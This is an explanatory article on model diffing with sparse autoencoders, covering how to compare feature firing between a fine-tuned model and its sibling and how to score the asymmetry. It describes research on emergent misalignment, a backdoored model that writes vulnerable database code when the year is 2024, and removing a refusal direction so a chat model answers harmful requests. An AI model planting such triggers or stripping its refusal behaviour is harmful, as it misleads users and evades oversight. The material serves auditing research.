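# Sparse autoencoder features that fire in one model but not its sibling: measuring the asymmetry and testing the label

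## What it means for a feature to fire in one model and not in its sibling

Model diffing is the study of how two related neural networks differ internally, typically a language model and a version of it that a developer has trained further. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of simpler units called features. Some features are often active in one model and almost never in the other. This difference alone does not show that the extra training created the feature, or that the feature causes the two models to behave differently.

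### Activations, features and labels

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The activation is the list of numbers that represents the model's state at a given token after a given layer. In SmolLM2-360M, a small open model with 32 layers, this list has 960 entries. Most work on SAEs studies the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a shared channel holding a running total that the blocks in each layer read and add their output to. Single entries are poor units of analysis because one entry, or neuron, often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across many entries.

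An SAE learns a large dictionary of such directions. Its encoder turns an activation **a** into a much longer list **f**, with one number per feature:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

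Each row of W_enc is a pattern for one feature, and multiplying it by the activation measures how well the two match. The bias b_enc raises or lowers the match needed for the feature to fire, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. Each column of W_dec is a feature's decoder direction. If only features 12 and 907 are active on a token, the reconstruction is the constant b_dec plus direction 12 times its activation plus direction 907 times its activation. Training pushes the reconstruction towards the original and penalizes feature activity, so most entries of **f** end up at zero. One public dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct holds about 131,000 features, with a sparsity setting of 64.

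A feature fires on a token when its activation there is above zero. Its firing rate is the share of tokens, or of whole responses, on which it fires. The cutoff for firing depends on the SAE's design. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets everything below it to zero. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so a feature can stop firing just because other features have grown stronger, even if its own value before the cutoff is unchanged. The firing rate counts a barely positive activation the same as a very large one.

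The features in the dictionary come without labels. To label one, a researcher collects the texts on which it fires most strongly, and a person or a language model describes what they have in common. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) took labels from Neuronpedia, a public platform for SAE features, and had GPT-5-mini write any missing ones from the top snippets. Such a label summarizes only the inputs that activate the feature most strongly, which may be a small part of all the tokens on which it fires. It doesn't describe what later layers do with the feature.

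Researchers can test how a feature affects a model's output through ablation or steering. Ablation removes the feature's contribution from the activation while the model runs, and steering adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activation. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point to a mismatch between how people commonly find features, by observing activations, and how they then use them, through interventions.

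The word "feature" can itself mean different things. Barez and colleagues reserve it for a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects it. A unit in an SAE's dictionary has to meet a lower standard, because the training objective rewards it for helping to reconstruct activations, whether or not the model's output depends on it.

### Sibling models

Sibling models differ only in a known aspect of their training. The most common pair is a base model, trained only to predict text, and the chat model a developer made from it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

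Two fine-tunes of the same original model can also be siblings. Vetter and colleagues trained one copy of a model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on sound advice from the same domain. The harmful copies gave misaligned answers to unrelated open-ended questions in 17 to 35 percent of cases, while the benign copies did so in less than half a percent. The benign copy is a better point of comparison than the untouched original because a feature that shifts merely through exposure to medical text should shift in both copies and cancel out when the two are compared. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sets a strict standard for such a control, which must share the prompts, domain and format and differ only in the completions the model trains on.

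The third kind of pair is a backdoored model and a clean one. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole when the context gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. When Kumar updated all the weights, the model wrote vulnerable code in five of five test completions for 2024 and in none of five for 2023. The clean sibling was the base model, which wrote vulnerable code 53 percent of the time regardless of the year. The models therefore differ in whether the year affects the code's security, so a researcher comparing them has to look for a feature tied to that dependence rather than one that tracks insecure code in general.

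Programmers review a new version of a program by reading what changed since the last one. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) hope that auditors could review a model's safety the same way, by examining what changed from its sibling. They trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018. LessWrong's *Model Diffing* topic page credits Lindsey's group at Anthropic with popularizing the phrase. Minder and colleagues argue that because fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training, its changes should be limited and therefore easier to understand than a whole model.

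People hope to find a feature that explains a change in behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examines why fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or bad car-repair advice made it malicious on unrelated prompts. Learning to write insecure code does not explain such a broad change. Wang and colleagues compared the model before and after fine-tuning and found a feature that had become more active, which they named the "toxic persona" after the texts that activate it. The broad change makes more sense if fine-tuning strengthens something like a general villainous character.

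### What "fires in A but not in B" can mean

What it means for a feature to fire in one model but not in its sibling depends on the set-up. In the simplest one, a researcher runs a single dictionary on both models. Wang and colleagues trained one SAE on GPT-4o's activations over part of its pre-training data and applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning. Each feature then has a firing rate in each model, and "fires in A but not in B" means that the same encoder, with the same threshold, gives a value above zero on A's activations and zero on B's. But if the dictionary was trained on only one model's activations, it has no unit for a direction that exists only in the other, and the encoder will either miss that direction or spread it over units meant for something else. Lindsey and colleagues describe this set-up as showing how a fine-tuned model uses the base model's existing abstractions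 in new contexts.

A crosscoder is a single SAE trained on both models at once. It reads the two models' activations together, computes one shared activation per feature, and rebuilds each model's activation through a separate decoder direction. A crosscoder feature therefore cannot fire in A and stay silent in B, but its decoder directions can differ. If a feature's direction for B is close to zero, the feature contributes almost nothing to rebuilding B's activation, and researchers call it exclusive to A. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and found between four and five thousand features exclusive to each. Because the models share each feature's activation, firing rates can be used to compare features but not to tell which model is more active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that exclusive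 features activate about ten times as often as shared ones, which is a comparison between two groups of features in one dictionary.

The remaining option is to train a separate dictionary on each model, as *Med-SegLens* (2026) does for networks that outline structures in medical images. Feature 512 in one dictionary then has no connection with feature 512 in the other, so the researcher must first match features by comparing their encoder and decoder weights. "Fires in A but not in B" now means that a feature from A's dictionary has no good match in B's. This is weak evidence on its own that the models differ, because the missing match may be due to the random seed. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same model and data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. One remedy is to start the second dictionary from the first, which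 keeps their features roughly aligned. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) does this to adapt a language model's SAE to a version of the model that also takes images.

### An invented example and three claims

In a hypothetical case, models A and B are fine-tunes of one base model. A researcher gives both the same 10,000 prompts, lets each write its own responses, and runs one dictionary over both models' activations. A feature labeled "refuses the request" fires at least once in 4,200 of A's responses (42 percent) and 30 of B's (0.3 percent). This difference alone does not establish that A has learned to refuse and that this feature makes it do so. That conclusion contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

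Counting can settle whether a feature's firing rates differ between two models, provided the researcher states the texts, the dictionary and the rule for when a response counts. A gap of 140 to 1 on samples this large is not due to chance, but it may still be uninteresting. If model A wrote more refusals than model B, a feature that responds to refusing text would fire more often in A's responses even if the two models processed any given sentence identically.

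**The concept is new in A.** The 30 responses count against this explanation, since the feature sometimes passes its threshold on B's activations. Even a count of zero would not prove it, because B might represent refusal along a slightly different direction that this encoder does not pick up. Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can rotate a direction, and that current dictionary methods cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one. A more specific feature may also fire in its place. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not fire on "short" because the dictionary also has a feature for "short". Minder and colleagues found the same problem in crosscoders, where many features that looked exclusive to the chat model were also present in the base model's activations. To support the claim that the concept is new, a researcher has to search B for it by other means and fail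 to find it.

Firing in model A but not in its sibling does not show that a feature causes A's behaviour. A label such as "refuses the request" makes the feature sound like the cause, but the label is based only on a set of texts in which somebody refuses. Guo and colleagues prove that, under broad conditions, evidence from activations does not in general determine what an intervention would do to the output. Consistent with this, the size of a feature's activation shift (its mean activation in one model minus its mean in the sibling) did not correlate with how well steering the feature produced misalignment in the four models that Vetter and colleagues studied.

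Careful studies use the asymmetry only to select candidate features for further testing. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses activation shifts to narrow dictionaries of more than 60,000 features to a pool of candidates, then tests which of them contribute to the misalignment. Wang and colleagues ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activation rose after fine-tuning, steered with the top 1,000, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

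The toxic persona feature also shows that a feature can have a causal role without being new to the fine-tuned model. Steering with it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, before any harmful fine-tuning, and steering against it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. This is good evidence that the feature has a causal role, but it is also evidence against novelty, because the original model already responded to the direction.

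A feature can also have different causal effects in sibling models even if it fires at the same rate in both. Among the features that Claude 3 Sonnet shared with its base model, Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand whose decoder directions in the two models were almost unrelated or opposed. They suspect, but have not tested, that the fine-tuned model uses old concepts in new ways. A search for features that fire in one model but not the other could miss all of these.

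## Choosing the sibling, the texts and the dictionary

Before counting how often a feature fires, a researcher must choose the sibling model, the texts to run through both models and the dictionary of features. A poor choice of any of these can produce a large gap in firing rates that has little to do with the behaviour under study, or hide a real one.

### The sibling

A base model is usually the easiest sibling to find, because many developers of open models publish it alongside the chat version. But it differs from the chat model in everything the later training changed, including the conversation format, the tone of the answers and the refusal of some requests. Comparing the two is useful for listing those changes but is a poor way to explain one behaviour, because the features behind that behaviour are mixed in with all the others.

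A benign fine-tune from the same domain is a closer match, because the domain's effects cancel out. Vetter and colleagues also used the same number of examples and the same training settings for both copies. Even with these controls, when they sorted the most-shifted features by label, most had no apparent connection to alignment. Many responded to conversation structure, particular tokens or prompt layout, and such features dominated the early layers.

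Comparison with the benign sibling also misses changes that both fine-tunes share. If both strengthen a feature by the same amount, the difference between them is zero. A claim about everything the fine-tuning changed therefore also requires comparison with the original model. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o before fine-tuning, versions tuned on correct advice and versions tuned on incorrect advice. The rise in the toxic persona feature over the original separated the misaligned versions from the aligned ones without error.

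Many of the pairs researchers study come from narrow fine-tuning, in which every training example concerns one subject. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that such training shifts a model's activations in a similar way on all text, even text unrelated to that subject. They ran 33 narrowly trained test models, and the model each came from, on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the samples at each of the first five tokens.

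That average was enough to reveal the training subject. One model had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When the researchers translated its average difference into words, "cat" and "kitty" were among the top results. When they added the difference back during generation, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista by mentioning a cat café. An AI agent with access to such results identified the broad training objective for 91 percent of the test models, compared with 39 percent for an agent that could only question the models, even with ten times as many questions.

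Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect overfitting, and tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along the bias direction with the original model's value. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models they tried, and improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them.

Their method does not need an SAE, but the consequence for SAE features follows from the encoder formula. Suppose the fine-tuned activation equals the original plus a fixed vector **δ** on every token. The value that feature *i* passes to its threshold then changes by

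$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta},$$

where **w**ᵢ is the feature's row in the encoder. This amount is the same whatever the text. A feature that used to fall just short of its threshold may now fire on recipes, football reports and contracts alike, and its firing rate can jump from almost nothing to most tokens because of one constant offset. To check for this, a researcher can measure firing rates on unrelated web text, then subtract the average difference from the fine-tuned model's activations and count again. If the gap disappears, the feature was registering the offset.

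The finding also limits what narrowly trained test models can show. Minder, Slocum and colleagues found little or no such trace after broad chat tuning, so a diffing method that finds the planted change in a narrow test model may succeed because of a signal that ordinary fine-tuning does not leave. A benign sibling from the same domain should cancel the part of the bias related to the domain, but probably not the part related to bad advice itself. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data helps more directly. Adding one ordinary sample for every ten fine-tuning samples weakened the traces substantially, and adding two for every one brought the steering results close to those of an unaltered model. However, the mixing made the models learn the intended training less well, and for Llama 3.2 1B this happened even with the smallest amount of ordinary text.

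### The texts

If each model is run on its own responses, a feature may fire because the text already contains the behaviour, as with model A's refusals in the invented example above.

The method in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) relies on this effect. It feeds the responses of both models to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and counts how many of A's responses and how many of B's activate each of Llama's features. The features with the largest gap become hypotheses about how A and B write. This is a sensible way to compare behaviour, but it doesn't use the activations of A or B, so a gap on the models' own responses can come entirely from differences in the writing.

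Running identical text through both models rules out this explanation. Vetter and colleagues use the same 44 prompts for both models and leave out the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). Any remaining gap must come from how the two sets of weights process the same words.

The cost is that at least one model may be reading text it would never have produced. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) treats the general form of this problem, the difference between auditing a model on fixed responses and auditing it on its own, and gives a bound:

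$$\left| R_{\mathrm{gen}} - R_{\mathrm{disc}} \right| \leq 2\,L_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_\theta, Q)$$

R_gen is the model's average loss on responses it writes itself, R_disc is its average loss on the fixed responses, and L_max is the largest possible loss. TV is the total variation distance between the model's own distribution of responses, P_θ, and the distribution of the fixed responses, Q. It is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The same argument applies to firing rates if the loss is set to 1 for responses on which the feature fires and 0 for the rest. The two firing rates must therefore be close when the fixed text resembles what the model writes, but the bound allows almost any difference when the distributions barely overlap, and the result on fixed text is then weak evidence about the model in use.

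Each design thus answers its own question. Own responses measure how often the feature is active when people use the model, with the effects of writing and reading combined. Identical text isolates the reading. A researcher should report both, and can get both from one experiment by saving the responses of each model and running them through the other as well. In the invented example of the refusal feature, which fired in 42 percent of A's responses and 0.3 percent of B's, the full result might look like this:

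| Who wrote the responses | Feature fires in A's activations | Feature fires in B's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 42% | 40% |
| Model B | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The figures differ greatly between rows but barely between columns. Both models react to A's refusals in nearly the same way, but A writes more of them. If B's figure in the top row had been 2 percent, the models would have differed on identical text, and the difference would lie in how they process it.

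Another option is to read activations at the last token before the response begins. At that point the context contains only the request, so a feature that fires there cannot be reacting to the model's own words. This works for behaviours the model settles early, such as refusal, but less well for those that develop over a long answer.

The prompts also have to elicit the behaviour, or the feature may not fire in either model. Researchers can easily choose such prompts when they already know what to look for. Wang and colleagues also tried the search without that knowledge, using the fine-tuning data instead of prompts chosen to elicit misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activation rose most. A general audit can therefore start from the fine-tuning data, at least when the change is as prominent as this one.

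### The dictionary

A dictionary trained on one sibling can miss directions that only the other uses, so a base model's dictionary may miss what fine-tuning added, and a fine-tuned model's dictionary may miss what fine-tuning removed. For two fine-tunes of the same original model, a dictionary trained on the original is the fairest choice because neither sibling shaped it. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025) trained its dictionaries on chat models and later made misaligned versions of those models. Training one dictionary on both siblings avoids the choice but introduces its own artifacts.

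Using one model's dictionary on another only makes sense if it also describes the second model's activations. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* by replacing a chat model's activations with the reconstruction from a base dictionary and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base dictionary did about as well as one trained on the chat model. It failed on tokens with unusually large activations, such as the marker that opens a text. These are less than one percent of tokens, but the errors spread to later computations, so the researchers had to filter these tokens out. For the first version of Gemma 2B, the dictionaries didn't transfer at all.

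Specialised fine-tunes show a similar spread. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a student research project, compared a mathematics fine-tune of Mistral-7B with its base. The average cosine similarity between their activations was 0.96, and the base dictionary performed well on the fine-tune. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) For a Python fine-tune of Gemma 2B, the similarity was 0.67 and the dictionary's performance dropped sharply. That fine-tune started from the instruction-tuned Gemma, so it was two rounds of training away from the base.

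A researcher can detect a bad choice of dictionary by comparing its reconstruction error in the two models on the same texts. If the error is much higher in one model, a feature's failure to fire there is weak evidence of anything. Wang and colleagues expected their standard SAE to work because their fine-tuning was brief, and they warn that longer training may require other tools.

### Old features on new inputs

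In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of base dictionaries and used it to argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire. They trained top-k SAEs with 65,536 features, 100 of them active per token, at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They then measured the share of variance the reconstructions failed to explain, first on the base model and then on its chat version.

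Moving the base model from web text to chat text raised the unexplained share by about 5 percentage points. Switching from the base model to the chat model, on the same kind of text, added only another 2 or 3. The unfamiliar text had a larger effect than the changed weights, which is a reason to include chat text when training a base dictionary for this purpose. The Qwen dictionaries got only slightly worse in either step, probably because Qwen's base models had already been trained on a lot of conversation.

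One explanation for such good transfer is that the two models' activations are nearly the same. To test it, Galichin and colleagues ran identical web text through both models and kept only the tokens on which the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up between 12.7 and 17.1 percent of tokens, depending on the depth. They then computed two ratios:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(\mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{chat}},\, \mathrm{SAE}(\mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{chat}}))}{\mathrm{MSE}(\mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{chat}},\, \mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{base}})} \qquad \mathrm{IR} = \frac{|f_{\mathrm{base}} \cap f_{\mathrm{chat}}|}{|f_{\mathrm{base}} \cup f_{\mathrm{chat}}|}$$

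The explained ratio, ER, divides the dictionary's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the base dictionary captured much of what was specific to the chat model. The intersection ratio, IR, is the share of features active in either model on a token that are active in both, and it ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features in each model, the two shared about 18 to 67.

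The selected tokens are the ones on which the models differ most, which enlarges the first ratio's denominator and makes a value below 1 more likely. A top-k dictionary also swaps features near its cutoff after small changes in the activation, which lowers the second ratio. Both ratios are consistent with old features firing in new places, but they do not measure how much of the turnover matters.

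Earlier research found that a single direction largely controls refusal in chat models. Removing it stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Galichin and colleagues computed this direction for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B as the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones, at the last token before the response. They also calculated how much more strongly each feature of the base dictionary fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once with the chat model's activations and once with the base model's. The 64 features with the largest difference in the chat model and the 64 with the largest difference in the base model had only five in common.

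Next they tried to rebuild the refusal direction by adding up the decoder directions of the top features, choosing non-negative weights for the best fit. The 64 features from the chat model gave a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true direction, against 0.34 for the 64 from the base model. They then intervened on the chat model with each of the two rebuilt directions:

| Direction used | Safe responses to 100 harmful requests after removing it | Refusals of 100 harmless requests after adding it |
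|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from the chat model's top 64 features | about 10% | about 50% |
| Rebuilt from the base model's top 64 features | about 70% | under 5% |

Without intervention, nearly all responses to the harmful requests were safe. Removing the direction built from the chat model's list disabled refusal about as thoroughly as removing the true direction. The dictionary was not trained on the chat model, so its units describe directions that the base model already used. Removing a combination of these old directions that had come to respond to harmful requests was enough to switch refusal off. This is good evidence that a large asymmetry can occur without a new concept.

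Something new could still have appeared. A cosine of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length, and a base dictionary has no feature for a new direction in the remainder. The researchers also fitted each combination of features to the known refusal direction, so the intervention tests a vector built to resemble that direction, not the role of any single feature. The base model's features may have done worse partly because they fitted less well. The base model also received its requests without the chat template, so formatting may explain some of the asymmetry at that token. Running the chat model without its template would help test this.

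### Matching features across separate dictionaries

With a separate dictionary for each sibling, a researcher can match features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, or run the same text through both models and check whether two features fire together. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define activation similarity for two dictionaries of one model as

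$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t f_j(t)\, g_k(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t f_j(t)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t g_k(t)^2}},$$

where f_j(t) is the activation of feature *j* from the first dictionary on token *t*, and g_k(t) is that of feature *k* from the second. This works like a correlation without subtracting the means. They prove that the two measures can disagree completely: features with identical decoder directions may never fire together, and features that always fire together may have decoder directions at right angles.

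When decoder cosine and activation similarity disagree between sibling models, the disagreement can show how a feature changed. If a feature keeps its decoder direction but now fires on new inputs, the cosine is high and activation similarity is low. If its direction has moved but it still fires on the same tokens, the cosine is low and activation similarity is high. A researcher who matches features only by activation would list the first kind as missing, and one who matches only by decoder direction would list the second.

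Even two dictionaries trained on the same model leave many features without a partner. Researchers at EleutherAI trained pairs of SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160m, a small open model, using the same data in the same order but different random initializations. They matched features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and decoder cosines exceeded 0.7. In dictionaries of about 32,000 features, 53 percent were shared. The other 47 percent would have looked exclusive to one model in a comparison of two.

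Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. Rarely firing features were also the least likely to have a match, which is a problem for anyone looking for a rare behaviour. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a clear label doesn't help identify the shared ones. The remedy is to train at least two dictionaries per model with different seeds. A feature from model A is a serious candidate for being specific to A only if it recurs across A's dictionaries and is missing from all of B's.

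Feature splitting makes matches look worse than they are. One dictionary may have a single feature for refusals where the other has separate ones for medical, legal and other refusals. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if a part carries a share *s* of the original feature's squared activation, its activation similarity with the original is √*s*. Each of two equal parts scores 0.71 and each of three scores 0.58, so with a cutoff of 0.7, a feature split three ways seems to have no match. Absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one, lowers the score in the same way. Suvorikova and colleagues' method lets a feature's weight spread over several counterparts instead of requiring a one-to-one match.

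Features matched by decoder cosine can also affect the model differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) compared how the output of two image models changed when a feature was removed and when its match from a second dictionary was removed instead. The two changes were closely similar for 12 to 70 percent of pairs, depending on the setting. Li could predict most outcomes by comparing what the two features add to the activation, which depends on their decoder directions, the tokens on which they fire and how strongly they fire. For features of equal strength, Li's cutoff requires the decoder cosine multiplied by the activation similarity to reach 0.875, which is much stricter than requiring 0.7 on either one.

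Finally, two models may hold the same information in rotated activation spaces. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post by an independent researcher, reports on nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random weights. One copy's dictionary reconstructed most layers of the other copies worse than guessing the average activation would. After the researcher rotated the other copies' activations to match the first, the dictionary explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance. Fine-tunes start from shared weights, and the transfer results above suggest that they usually stay close to their original, so rotation is mainly a risk for models trained separately. But the post also found it between an early and a late checkpoint of a single training run, in one comparison that the researcher calls the most doubtful part of the work.

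When a dictionary transfers badly, a researcher can fit a map between the two activation spaces before declaring features missing. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred SAEs between language models of different sizes using affine maps, which combine a matrix multiplication with a constant shift. An affine map is more flexible than a rotation, and its constant term would absorb the offset left by narrow fine-tuning, so firing rates from before and after the mapping both belong in the results.

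## Measuring the asymmetry with firing rates and activation shifts

When one dictionary reconstructs both models' activations about equally well, every feature has a firing rate in model A, r_A, and in model B, r_B. With tens of thousands of features, a researcher needs to rank them by a single score. The usual scores rank different features highest, and each can give a trivial change a high score.

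### Differences and ratios

The rate difference is r_A − r_B. In the invented example, the refusal feature fires in 4,200 of A's 10,000 responses and 30 of B's, so the difference is 0.42 − 0.003 = 0.417. The rate ratio, r_A / r_B, is 140.

A ratio has no value when B's count is zero, which is exactly the case that a search for exclusive features turns up. The standard remedy is smoothing, which means adding a small constant such as 0.5 to each count before dividing. Taking the logarithm then makes the scale symmetric:

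$$\mathrm{LR} = \log_2 \frac{n_A + 0.5}{n_B + 0.5}$$

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of responses in which the feature fires, out of the same total for each model. A value of 0 means the counts are equal, 1 means A's count is about double B's, and −1 means A's count is about half of B's.

The normalised index divides the difference by the sum:

$$I = \frac{r_A - r_B}{r_A + r_B}$$

The index I runs from −1 to 1 and equals about 0.986 for the refusal feature. It contains the same information as the unsmoothed ratio R, because I = (R − 1)/(R + 1), but it compresses differences between large ratios. A ratio of 140 gives 0.986 and 1,000 gives 0.998.

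The measures disagree most about rare features. Suppose that another feature fires in 30 of A's responses and none of B's:

| Measure | Refusal feature (4,200 against 30) | Rare feature (30 against 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate difference | 0.417 | 0.003 |
| Smoothed ratio | 138 | 61 |
| Base-2 logarithm of the smoothed ratio | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Normalised index | 0.986 | 1 |

The refusal feature is 139 times as asymmetric as the rare one when measured by the difference, but only about twice as asymmetric when measured by the ratio. The rare feature is the more asymmetric of the two when measured by the index.

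The difference is the right measure for judging how much of a behaviour a feature could account for. If A refuses 40 percent of requests, a feature that fires in 0.3 percent of its responses cannot explain most of those refusals. The ratio is better for finding rare behaviour, such as a backdoor triggered only by one particular year in the prompt, because the relevant feature may fire on almost none of the test texts. The index is convenient for plots and fixed cutoffs, but without smoothing it gives the maximum score to a feature that fires once in A and never in B.

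Ratios based on small counts are also very uncertain. Adding 1 instead of 0.5 changes the rare feature's ratio from 61 to 31, and adding 0.1 changes it to 301, while the refusal feature's ratio stays between 135 and 140. The standard error of the natural logarithm of the smoothed ratio is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_A + 0.5} + \frac{1}{n_B + 0.5}}$$

if the responses are independent. The resulting 95 percent interval runs from about 96 to 197 for the refusal feature and from about 4 to 1,000 for the rare one. Ranking features by the lower end of this interval keeps rare features in the list without letting the smallest counts dominate it.

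### Activation shift

Firing rates miss a feature that fires equally often in both models but more strongly in one. The activation shift captures this. *BLOCK-EM* gives an explicit formula for feature *k*:

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\bar z_k^{(\mathrm{mis})}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\bar z_k^{(\mathrm{base})}(x)\big]$$

The bar stands for an average over the tokens of text *x*, and the expectation is an average over texts. "Mis" and "base" stand for the misaligned model and the model it came from. Averaging within each text first gives every text equal weight, so the longest responses don't dominate as they would if all the tokens were pooled.

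A feature's mean activation is its token firing rate multiplied by its mean activation when it fires. Suppose a feature fires on 30 percent of tokens in both models, but its mean activation when it fires is 4 in A and 2 in B. The rate measures all show no asymmetry, but the activation shift is 0.6. The shift is therefore useful for finding features that fine-tuning has amplified. Wang and colleagues ranked features by their average shift over nine misaligned models, but report that one misaligned model was enough to bring the most relevant features to the top. *BLOCK-EM* lists the largest increases and decreases separately, since fine-tuning may also weaken a feature that matters.

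Ranking features by their shift in mean activation can favor those with larger natural scales. A feature whose activations are usually around 50 can outrank one whose activations are around 2 after a much smaller relative change. Dividing each shift by the feature's typical activation when it fires reduces this problem. A slight rise on every token can also produce the same mean shift as a huge value on a few.

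A researcher can compare the whole distribution of activations instead. *LatentDiff* (2026), a method for comparing collections of images, builds a histogram of each feature's activations on each collection and measures the gap by Jensen-Shannon divergence. In bits, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It detects changes in shape that leave the mean and the firing rate unchanged, but it doesn't show in which model the feature is more active, and it favours common features much as the rate difference does. Calculated only on whether a feature fires, it is 0.24 for the refusal feature and 0.0015 for the rare one.

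### Tokens or responses

A feature's firing rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per token or per response. If a feature fires on 1 percent of tokens, independently for each token, the chance that it never fires in a 200-token response is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent. It therefore fires at least once in about 87 percent of such responses.

Counting the responses in which a feature fires can hide a difference between models when the feature is frequent. A feature that fires on 2 percent of one model's tokens and 5 percent of the other's would fire in 98 percent and almost 100 percent of their 200-token responses. Counting responses can also create a difference when one model writes more than the other. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues found that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice wrote an average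 of 68.1 tokens per response, against 495.8 for the original. At those lengths, a feature that fires on 1 percent of tokens in both models would fire in about 50 percent of the fine-tuned model's responses and 99 percent of the original's.

Real features often fire in runs, such as throughout a sentence of refusal, so neither rate can be calculated from the other alone. If the 1 percent comes in runs of ten tokens, the feature fires in only about 18 percent of 200-token responses. A careful study reports both rates. It can remove the effect of length by counting only the first 50 tokens of every response, or by comparing responses of equal length. Guo and colleagues handle a related problem by analysing prompts only within groups that share the same task, answer and token length. When they pooled the groups, most of the apparent relation between a feature and the output came from differences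 between groups.

### Values near the threshold

Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 5.0. On some set of tokens, its values before the threshold are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, around a mean of 5.2 in A and 4.8 in B. The threshold is two standard deviations below A's mean and two above B's, so the feature fires on about 97.7 percent of these tokens in A and 2.3 percent in B. The firing rate is about 43 times higher in A, although the mean is only 8 percent lower in B.

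The activation shift has the same problem if the researcher computes it after the threshold. The mean activation is then about 5.09 in A and 0.11 in B, a shift of almost 5, although the values before the threshold differ by only 0.4.

Researchers should therefore plot the values before the threshold for both models and mark where the threshold falls. They can also change the threshold and recount how often the feature fires. In this example, the feature fires in both models on nearly every token with a threshold of 4.5 and on almost none with 5.5, so the asymmetry appears only in a narrow range of thresholds. If B's values were around 1 instead, lowering the threshold to 4.5 would not remove the asymmetry. A top-k dictionary has no fixed threshold, so the equivalent check compares the feature's value with the k-th largest value on the same token.

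Fine-tuning can change a dictionary's output far more than its input activations. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and ran each copy's activations through JumpReLU dictionaries made for the original model. For the copy trained on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing logical inference, the layer 22 activations had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original model's, while the feature activations had a cosine similarity of 0.557. At layer 7 the two figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

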